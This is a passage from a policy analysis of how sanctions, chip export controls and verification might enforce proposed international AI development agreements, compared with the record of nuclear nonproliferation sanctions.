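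Miller pointed to France and Pakistan as cases where inducements failed. Coe thinks the inducements failed because both governments expected to receive the benefits whether or not they gave up the bomb, so the offers gave them no reason to comply. Pauly makes a parallel argument about threats, which fail when the target expects punishment whatever it does.

Miller replied in the roundtable that he had not claimed that inducements work less well in general. He said they were important in Iran and might have worked in Pakistan if the United States had offered more, such as a stronger formal alliance. The remaining disagreement is about why the offers to Pakistan failed, which Coe blames on the lack of conditions and Miller on the size of the offer.

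Pakistan's history gives each explanation some support. American aid continued in the 1980s after Zia had broken his promises, which fits Coe's explanation. The offer of May 1998 did depend on Pakistan not testing, but it was probably too small without a defence guarantee and too doubtful without the backing of Congress.

Even if Coe is right about the target's calculation, rewards and punishments differ for the sender. When a threat works, the target gives way before the sender has to do much to carry it out, but when an offer of a reward works, the sender has to provide the reward. Rewards, unlike sanctions, may also tempt other governments to start programmes so that they can be rewarded for giving them up. And some rewards are unwelcome to the target. North Korea, for example, fears economic opening.

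Pauly adds that lifting sanctions should not count as a reward, because it only ends a punishment. The distinction matters in practice, since offering a frightened government more aid does little to convince it that sanctions will stop or that it will not be attacked.

### How much nine countries can prove

The table covers only nine countries, but even if each of the four conditions tested in pairs could only be high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations. Several conditions also tend to occur together. The countries that depended most on the United States usually had its protection, and the United States usually confronted them early. This makes it hard to say how much of South Korea's restraint came from dependence rather than from US protection or early confrontation.

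The cases also influenced one another. Libyan negotiators had watched the invasion of Iraq, and North Korean officials cite what happened to Iraq and Libya. An outcome is weaker evidence when the government was reacting to an earlier case. The sample is also biased because it leaves out governments that never started a programme for fear of sanctions.

Motives are harder still to establish. Pauly thinks the fear of handing the bomb to a Black-majority government is enough to explain South Africa's disarmament. Möser, who also used archives and interviews, found no support for this. Historians disagree about South Africa even though they can read its government's files, so they can be much less sure about Pakistan or North Korea. Saddam's recordings became available because American forces captured them, and officials could speak more freely about Libya after Gaddafi's fall. Much of the inside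 evidence therefore comes from governments that gave up their programmes and later lost power, and far less comes from those that kept their weapons.

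## How proposed AI agreements would punish a violator

As of December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not accepted any binding international limit on AI development, so a state that violates one is still hypothetical. AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments at several international summits. The EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI are law, but they regulate companies and do not create obligations between governments.

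In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI.) On 19 November Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has said that the United States opposes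 "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Days before that meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, mainly to hold back China, though it licenses some sales. All the drafts below would deny chips to a violator, a measure the United States already uses against China, which has broken no AI agreement.

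### Four drafts

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles with commentary. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has nearly the same penalties but a different way of deciding on them.

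The other two proposals focus on compute, the chips and data centres that AI systems need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt the largest training runs.

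| Draft | Who decides on a breach | Penalties | States outside | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A council of the US and China, by consensus | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, sanctions; sabotage or force as a last resort | No AI chips above a small scale; sabotage or force if they try to build superintelligence | Iran, Iraq, North Korea; the Chemical Weapons Convention |
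| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A 15-member council, by majority | The same | The same | The same, plus the IAEA's board |
| Belfield | An international AI agency checks compliance; chip-exporting states act on it | No large imports of the most advanced chips | The same as for a state not found compliant | NPT rules on nuclear exports |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An international inspection body, with national regulators | Loss of chips and chipmaking parts, fines, trade sanctions | Governments refuse export licences to flagged buyers | The IAEA, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Chemical Weapons Convention |

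### The superintelligence agreement, article by article

Scher and colleagues would ban using more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train an AI system. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

Under Article II, exceeding the training limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. Acton wanted a similar rule for the most serious breaches of nuclear safeguards.

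Under Articles X and XI of the draft, a member that suspects another of a violation complains to it directly. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The accuser can then go to the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage and force. The draft takes most of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halves the time to reply because AI changes so quickly.

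The council acts by consensus, so either member could block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection of its own sites. In practice, the two governments could use the council only against third countries. The Security Council's permanent members can similarly protect themselves with their vetoes.

Article XII partly makes up for the veto by letting any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It can sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the final penalty would be an attack by the other, and both have nuclear weapons. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified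 attack, but it is hard to believe either country would keep that promise.

Article XII also forbids using Protective Actions to change a regime or take territory. Gaddafi's negotiators repeatedly asked for an assurance against regime change, and Iraq never received one. The attacker must publish its conditions for stopping, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the banned work has ended. But these terms cover only sabotage and force, and neither Article XI nor Article XII sets conditions for ending sanctions. If lifting sanctions required the council's consensus, one member could prolong them indefinitely, as the United States could with Iraq.

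**States that leave or never join (Articles I and XV).** A state must give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, other members may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence. The commentary cites the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for punishing a state that has left a treaty, while acknowledging that the sanctions did not stop the country's weapons programme. It also suggests stronger barriers that the draft leaves out, such as giving the United States and China each a switch that permanently shuts down the other's chip clusters, or making new chips need regular approval from several governments to keep working.

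A state could not escape the agreement's limits by staying outside it, as India and Pakistan stayed outside the NPT, because the draft denies non-members any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. The draft also justifies force against non-members, including pre-emptive attacks, as self-defence under the UN Charter, which is a disputed reading of the Charter.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let its council find a violation by majority vote. The council would include the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, all without a veto, so the United States or China could lose a vote about its own conduct. This is fairer to smaller countries, but it gives the two governments whose membership matters most a reason to stay out. Majority voting also doesn't guarantee quick action. At five meetings, the IAEA's board, the model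 for these voting rules, put off reporting Iran's latest breach to the Security Council.

### Penalties that work through the chip supply

Belfield bases the Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the NPT, which forbids members to export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the material is under safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and help check compliance. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state not found compliant, whether it had joined and cheated or never joined. The proposal does not include force, and sales could resume once the state complied.

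Belfield thinks the supply chain for advanced chips should be easier to monitor and secure than the one for nuclear material, because fewer companies are involved. Each of the nuclear-related goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling helps a buyer only briefly, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months.

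Belfield expects governments to join because they fear dangerous AI themselves, want to keep buying chips, and do not want a "compute haven" to undercut their rules. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and research into training AI with less compute, but argues that American export controls already create these incentives. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was relatively small and that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.

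This proposal is difficult to apply to China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, and the penalty for China would then be a restriction it already faces. He argues that the agreement would at least offer a way to loosen that restriction if China's assurances could be verified, which current export controls do not. Chip access would therefore be more of an inducement for China than a threat, and its value would depend on whether China believes the United States would sell the chips.

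The Compute Pause Button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, adds penalties for firms. A chipmaker that hid shipments or exceeded its quota could lose its production licence, pay fines or lose access to chipmaking tools. National regulators would impose many of these penalties, so they would do little when the violator is the regulator's own government. The international body that tracks chips might have no formal power over states, in which case it would have to rely on other governments to cut off supplies or impose sanctions.

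One of the plan's mechanisms could also stop chips that a violator already has. Each chip would do a fixed amount of computing and then stop until its owner obtained a new licence, which regulators could refuse. A software version might be ready within a year, but a well-resourced owner could tamper with it, and a government that meant to break the agreement would probably have the resources to do so. Tamper-resistant hardware would need several years of research.

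### Why a determined state would give way

Sanctions failed against several nuclear programmes because the governments valued the bomb more than the trade they lost. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on persuasion to avoid that problem. They think nobody would win a race to superintelligence, so leaders who understood this would not want to cheat. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly all other states, using sanctions where necessary, or to suppress the work of those that refuse. Military force would remain available under their draft agreement if some leaders still thought superintelligence would benefit them.

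Sanctions therefore have a narrow role. A government that fears superintelligence hardly needs the threat of sanctions to comply, and one that wants superintelligence badly enough may endure them. The draft does not explain why such a government would back down before others used force.

Other countries might also have little time to persuade a violator. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the 16 chips a country could run unmonitored would need about four years to reach the draft's training limit. But a government that seized a monitored data centre with 10,000 of them could reach it in a little over two days, less than the five days it would have to answer a complaint. That would still leave it far from superintelligence. A run 100 times larger, the size Belfield gives as the usual 2024 threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny, would take 100,000 chips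 about 23 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place might give other countries little time to react. They accept the risk so that people can keep using existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough.

The precedents for Article XII are the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet worm, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show what governments can do but do not guarantee that it will work. That caution is justified, because after the 2025 strikes American agencies still thought that Iran could build a weapon within about a year, and inspectors did not return to Iraq for almost four years after the 1998 bombing.

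The proposals by Belfield and by Al Ramiah and colleagues rely more on denying a government the means to train dangerous systems than on changing its mind. They aim to make such training, in the words of Al Ramiah and colleagues, "logistically and technically infeasible". These controls can succeed even if the government never complies, but only while it cannot make or smuggle enough chips and cannot train powerful systems with fewer of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a violator could split a large training run into small pieces that each stay under a limit. They also cite research in which Google DeepMind trained models across loosely connected chips with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them. This method weakens any limit based on how closely chips are linked.

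### What researchers take from the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling chips as governments control fissile material. One of these, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would limit supplies to outsiders and promise to share AI's benefits. Another of the 43 works, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes rivals that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any of them from seeking dominance. This would resemble Article XII, but with no agreement and no council to review attacks.

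Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI has many ordinary uses, that private companies develop much of it, that software is harder to detect than nuclear material, and that governments disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also informative.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is a cautionary lesson. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities, and that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to block the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable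 to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

China could see a chip agreement run by American allies the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council that avoids this by giving China an equal veto, but it requires the American and Chinese governments to fear superintelligence more than falling behind. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

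## Where the nuclear record applies to AI and where it does not

Sanctions would probably work better against most states that broke an AI agreement than they did against states that sought nuclear weapons, because few countries can make advanced chips. They would probably be less effective against the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI. AI is also harder to police, whoever the violator is, because a training run can finish within weeks and anyone who holds a trained model can copy it.

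### Dependence on imported chips

Most governments depend on foreign suppliers for AI hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of the places where cloud companies rent out GPUs, the chips most widely used to train AI. Only 30 countries had any of these cloud regions, and the United States and China had 49 of the 101. The United States also held roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else.

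However, cutting off a violator's chip supply would take time to have an effect. A reactor needs new fuel at intervals, whereas a chip keeps working for years after delivery. Withholding chips limits what a violator can do later but does not stop a training run on the chips it already has.

Smuggling also weakens a cut-off, but how much depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. At 2025 prices, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s. Running at half speed, 5,000 H100s could exceed the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in under five days, but would need more than a year for a training run 100 times larger than that limit.

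China depends on imported AI chips much less than most countries do. Suppliers shipped about two million AI chips there in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia's share fell to 34 per cent, while Huawei and four other Chinese suppliers together had 47 per cent. Another research firm, TrendForce, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of the domestic market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). IDC's figures are the safer guide to what China still imports, because IDC counted shipments, whereas TrendForce made a forecast focused on high-end chips.

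Chinese chipmakers still have serious weaknesses. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, but its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot keep up with demand. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) explains that SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits, and gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Bloomberg's analysts expected in 2025 that Huawei would keep relying on stockpiles of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Huawei also used shell companies to get silicon from TSMC, obtaining enough in 2024 for about 1.4 million to 1.5 million AI chips, according to estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp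 up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

Better enforcement could therefore still hurt China. But the United States and its partners already withhold the best chips and tools, so they have less left to threaten. The United States had the same problem with Pakistan after 1990. China's government also makes companies seek approval before they import the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. It is giving up some computing power now to build its own industry, so a threat to stop those sales would put little pressure on it.

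If the United States violated an AI agreement, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could withhold chips or equipment that American firms need. But all four rely on the United States for their defence, the Netherlands through NATO.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

American export controls give some idea of what denying chips can achieve. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, the lag could grow to nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made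 their models harder to copy.

Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on one set of tests and the leading American model scored 83.4.

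The estimates in months are a better guide than test scores. Small differences in scores can hide large differences in ability, because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for the best American model. On an unpublished software test, it scored 44 per cent against 78. CAISI is an American agency, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

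A lag of seven or eight months is small given how much more computing power the Americans have. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. IFP calculates from past trends that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese labs recover half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

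Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP's estimate implies that each halving of a violator's compute delays it by a little over three months. To delay a violator by five years this way, senders would have to divide its compute by about 360,000, which amounts to a total ban. The relationship would probably stop holding well before that point, but it suggests that partial chip controls delay a violator by months rather than years.

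An agreement could make the controls more effective, because if the leading labs stopped building better models, a violator would have nothing new to distil. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. A violator that continued would have to develop each advance itself.

### Sanctions on major powers

No major power has given up nuclear weapons because of sanctions. The United States cut off almost all trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and kept the embargo until 1971. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, almost 14 years into the embargo, and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. The Soviet Union helped the programme at first, but it refused to supply a sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960, and China finished the work without help from either superpower.

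The United States imposed its embargo on China because of the Korean War and never offered to lift it if China gave up the bomb, so the embargo did not test whether sanctions could make China stop. It does show that a large, poor country could build nuclear weapons while cut off from the world's richest economy.

France is a closer parallel to chip controls. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license exports of powerful computers to France's nuclear weapons laboratories. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, and the refusal helped persuade its government to fund a national computer industry.

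Sanctions on major powers over other disputes have a poor record too. President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 because it had invaded Afghanistan. President Reagan lifted the ban in April 1981 under pressure from American farmers, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. Western governments imposed far wider sanctions on Russia in 2022, and three years later it was still fighting in Ukraine.

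Sanctions on a large economy can also be expensive for the country that imposes them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says American export controls forced his company to leave a $50 billion market to Huawei. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that foreign manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. None of the smaller states sanctioned for seeking nuclear weapons could retaliate on that scale.

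Economic size alone did not determine which states built nuclear weapons, since West Germany and Japan had large economies and never built a bomb. Both relied on American forces for protection. China did not rely on American protection in 1964 and does not now.

### What a violator would have to give up

South Africa's bombs were fairly cheap and earned nothing. But AI has attracted $581.7 billion from investors, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, though much of that investment has yet to pay off. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by Mint thinks China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030.

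Governments may care more about military uses. CAISI, for example, compared how well models solve cybersecurity challenges, and the best American model solved 71 per cent of them. A government that gives up a more advanced model may think it is giving up both a weapon and a source of growth.

But under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country would not have to give up AI altogether. It could keep using its chips as long as inspectors could check that the work was safe. Iran accepted a similar bargain in 2015, when it kept some of its uranium enrichment. V, the value of the capability in the target's calculation, is then only the extra value of a banned system over the permitted ones. That extra value will still be very large for a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance.

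Companies would lobby in both the sender and the target. American wheat growers won an exemption from the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan in less than two months, and chipmakers have much more money at stake. Some companies in the target would favour compliance. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed new models because it could not get enough advanced chips, so it would gain from a deal that restored supply. Huawei would lose from such a deal, because export controls keep its strongest competitor out of the market. Companies that profit from such sanctions may grow richer and more influential the longer the sanctions last.

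### Years against months

Libya held out against sanctions for 21 years and South Africa for 14, but AI changes much faster. METR, a research nonprofit, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would take. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026. It found that task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and every 3.9 months for open models, which anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

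The table divides the time each nuclear case took by these two rates.

| Case | Years of pressure before compliance | Doublings at 5.5 months | Doublings at 3.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Iran, 2006–15 | 9 | 19.6 | 27.7 |
| South Africa | 14 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Libya | 21 | 45.8 | 64.6 |

The last three rows are not forecasts. Thirty doublings would turn a ten-hour task into more than a million years of work, so the trend must slow or the measure must become meaningless long before then. A violator short of chips would also improve more slowly than the leading labs.

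South Korea's case is more useful because the trend could plausibly last another year. Over that year, task length would grow about 4.5 times at the slower rate and 8.4 times at the faster one. Even if sanctions worked as quickly as they did in South Korea, the violator could have a much more capable system by the time it gave way.

Fast progress can also work against a violator by making its chips obsolete. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At that rate, enough chips to train a leading model today would supply only a sixteenth of the compute needed to train one in two years. But this helps sanctions work only if other countries keep building larger models. If an agreement stops them, the violator's old chips remain good enough to overtake them.

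### What inspectors could count

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. Libya could load its centrifuge parts onto aircraft and let inspectors count what remained. An AI training run, by contrast, produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

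A government could copy the model file before inspectors arrived and then delete the original in front of them. The chance that a search finds what is hidden, *d* in the Iraq calculation, would be close to zero for a copied model, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from a search that found nothing. Even an honest government could not prove it had kept no copy, and Iraq's experience suggests that others might not believe its denial.

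People could always copy bomb designs, just as they can copy AI models. Inspectors could cope with this because a design is useless without fissile material, which is the hard part to make. The hard part of making an AI model is training it, and the file that stores a trained model contains the results of that training, so anyone who copies the file does not need to repeat it.

A hidden model still needs chips to run. Mozilla's configuration for serving Kimi K3 lists 64 or more, so a government could hide the model's file more easily than it could run the model on a large scale. Chip inspections would miss smaller models, which can run on ordinary computers.

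Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a method from nuclear arms control, in which inspectors watch everything that enters or leaves a site. The table shows what such checks could establish.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the gates of a data centre | Whether anyone moves chips in or out | Whether the country has other, undeclared sites |
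| Measuring power and heat | That a large cluster is running | Whether it is training AI or modelling the climate |
| Classifying the work from power and network data | Whether a job looks like AI training, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests | Whether an operator has disguised it, which nobody has tested systematically |
| Counting operations on each chip | How much computing the chip has done | Whether someone has altered the count, unless the counter resists tampering |

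Inspectors could start watching gates within two years, but tamper-resistant counters would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to bring them into wide use, or five and a half to eight years in all.

Undeclared sites were the main weakness of nuclear inspections. Baker found that the IAEA's original system repeatedly missed them, while the stronger one under the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms during construction and using suppliers' records to find secret data centres. But developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters, which would be harder to find.

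Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI training would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors solved. This is reasonable for training on thousands of specialised chips, but it does not cover proving that a state has destroyed a finished model. States imposing sanctions would therefore do better to demand that a violator stop training, which inspectors could check, than to make sanctions relief depend on deleting a model.

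### Promises to a state that fears falling behind

Gaddafi wanted assurance that the United States would not overthrow him. A country that violated an AI agreement might worry more that the country sanctioning it would use a pause to pull further ahead. If a country seven months behind the leader stops for a year while the leader secretly continues, it ends up 19 months behind. It might not find out in time, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models private for months, according to ChinaTalk.

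A state imposing sanctions could answer this fear by stopping too and letting foreign inspectors into its own data centres. The nuclear cases set no precedent for this, because the United States never offered to give up its own weapons in return for restraint by South Korea or Libya.

Even if both sides honored a halt, the leader would keep its advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that rivals are unlikely to see such a proposal as fair. Sharing the benefits of AI is one possible remedy, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists benefit sharing and credible promises of non-aggression among the subjects that need research.

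Some rewards would be easier to trust than others. A sender that allows chip sales can stop them again at any time, just as the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, but it cannot take back the weights of a permitted model once it has handed them over. Sharing weights would therefore be an unusually firm commitment, although the sender would also lose control over who used the model and for what.

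### Two hypothetical violators

Suppose two countries each let a company train a model far above the agreed limit. One is a mid-sized American ally that imports all its chips, and the other is a major power with its own chip industry.

| Condition | Mid-sized ally | Major power |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | High: chips, cloud services and defence | Low: mainly tools and memory that senders already withhold |
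| Size | Senders lose little by cutting it off | It can retaliate, and senders lose a large market |
| Value | Revenue and prestige | Revenue, military strength and a lead over its rival |
| Time | Months for a very large run | Perhaps weeks |
| Proof | Exporters know how many chips they sold | Nobody abroad has a full count of its chips |
| Assurance | Renewed supplies and continued protection | A halt by the sender too, under inspection |
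| Nearest nuclear case | South Korea in 1975–76 | China in 1950–64 |

Suppose an ally of the sender has 20,000 H100s. Running at half speed, they would need about 117 days for a training run 100 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. South Korea took about a year to give way, so the ally could finish the run before similar pressure worked. The sender would need to make its threat before the run began, when the ally could still back down quietly. If the run had already started, the sender could cut off cloud services at once, but it could not switch off chips inside the country unless they needed a regularly renewed licence to work.

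The exporters' sales records would give inspectors a good starting point. In Iraq, inspectors could trace nearly all the imported missiles but not the biological weapons Iraq had made itself. Inspectors in the AI case could not rule out smuggled chips or a hidden copy of the model. The ally would still have a strong reason to stop, because it would need new chips and protection for years.

A threat of sanctions could fail if the country making it urgently needed the ally's help, as the United States needed Pakistan's in the 1980s. It might also fail if a rival power supplied chips. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, so it could not easily replace American chips in 2026, but that may change within a few years.

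A major power that violated an AI agreement could finish a large training run before other governments agreed on a response. Those governments could try to block its imports of spare parts, tools and memory, but it would have prepared for that. Inspectors could visit only the sites it opened to them, and they would have no outside record of how many chips its factories had made.

The target's calculation shows how far apart the two cases are. A government complies when *p* × (S + O) is greater than V + R. All the values here are invented:

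| | *p* | S | O | *p* × (S + O) | V | R | V + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 72 | 30 | 10 | 40 | Complies |
| Major power | 0.4 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 80 | 40 | 120 | Absorbs the sanctions |
| Major power, sanctions three times as harsh | 0.4 | 60 | 20 | 32 | 80 | 40 | 120 | Absorbs the sanctions |
| Major power that mainly fears a rival, if the sender also halts | 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 10 | 30 | Complies |
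| Major power that mainly wants dominance, if the sender also halts | 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 80 | 10 | 90 | Absorbs the sanctions |

Tripling the harm from sanctions is far from enough to change the major power's decision. A verified halt by the sender does change it, but only if the major power wanted advanced AI mainly because its rival was building it. If it wants to dominate others, the sender's halt gives it a chance to get ahead. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these motives apart.

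### Whether AI is easier to sanction than the bomb

The best argument that AI is easier to sanction is about chips. According to Ansari, compute is a good target for controls because large training runs need a lot of electricity in known kinds of buildings, exporters can refuse to sell the chips, and regulators can measure the computing involved. Pakistan learned to make centrifuge equipment that it could no longer buy, but no country has yet reproduced the supply chain for the most advanced chips, and China still trails after years of heavy spending. A violator would also have no better models to copy if everyone else had stopped building them.

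This advantage may not last. Ansari warns that a few companies' dominance of chipmaking could end at about the time tamper-resistant controls become widely available. Export controls may even shorten that dominance by creating a protected market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. Better algorithms would also let a violator do more with the chips it has.

The best argument that AI is harder to sanction is that an agreement would have to restrain the United States and China first, because their companies are closest to building the systems it would ban. The NPT let the five strongest military powers keep their bombs, so nonproliferation sanctions had to work only on weaker states. The United States and China are the countries best able to withstand sanctions, and they would lose the most revenue and military advantage by complying. Either could also finish a banned model and copy it before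 sanctions had much effect.

The second argument matters more while the United States and China remain so far ahead. The first would matter more once both had agreed to stop building advanced AI, because they could then jointly use their control of chips against everyone else. If either refused, it could keep building and supply chips to other violators.
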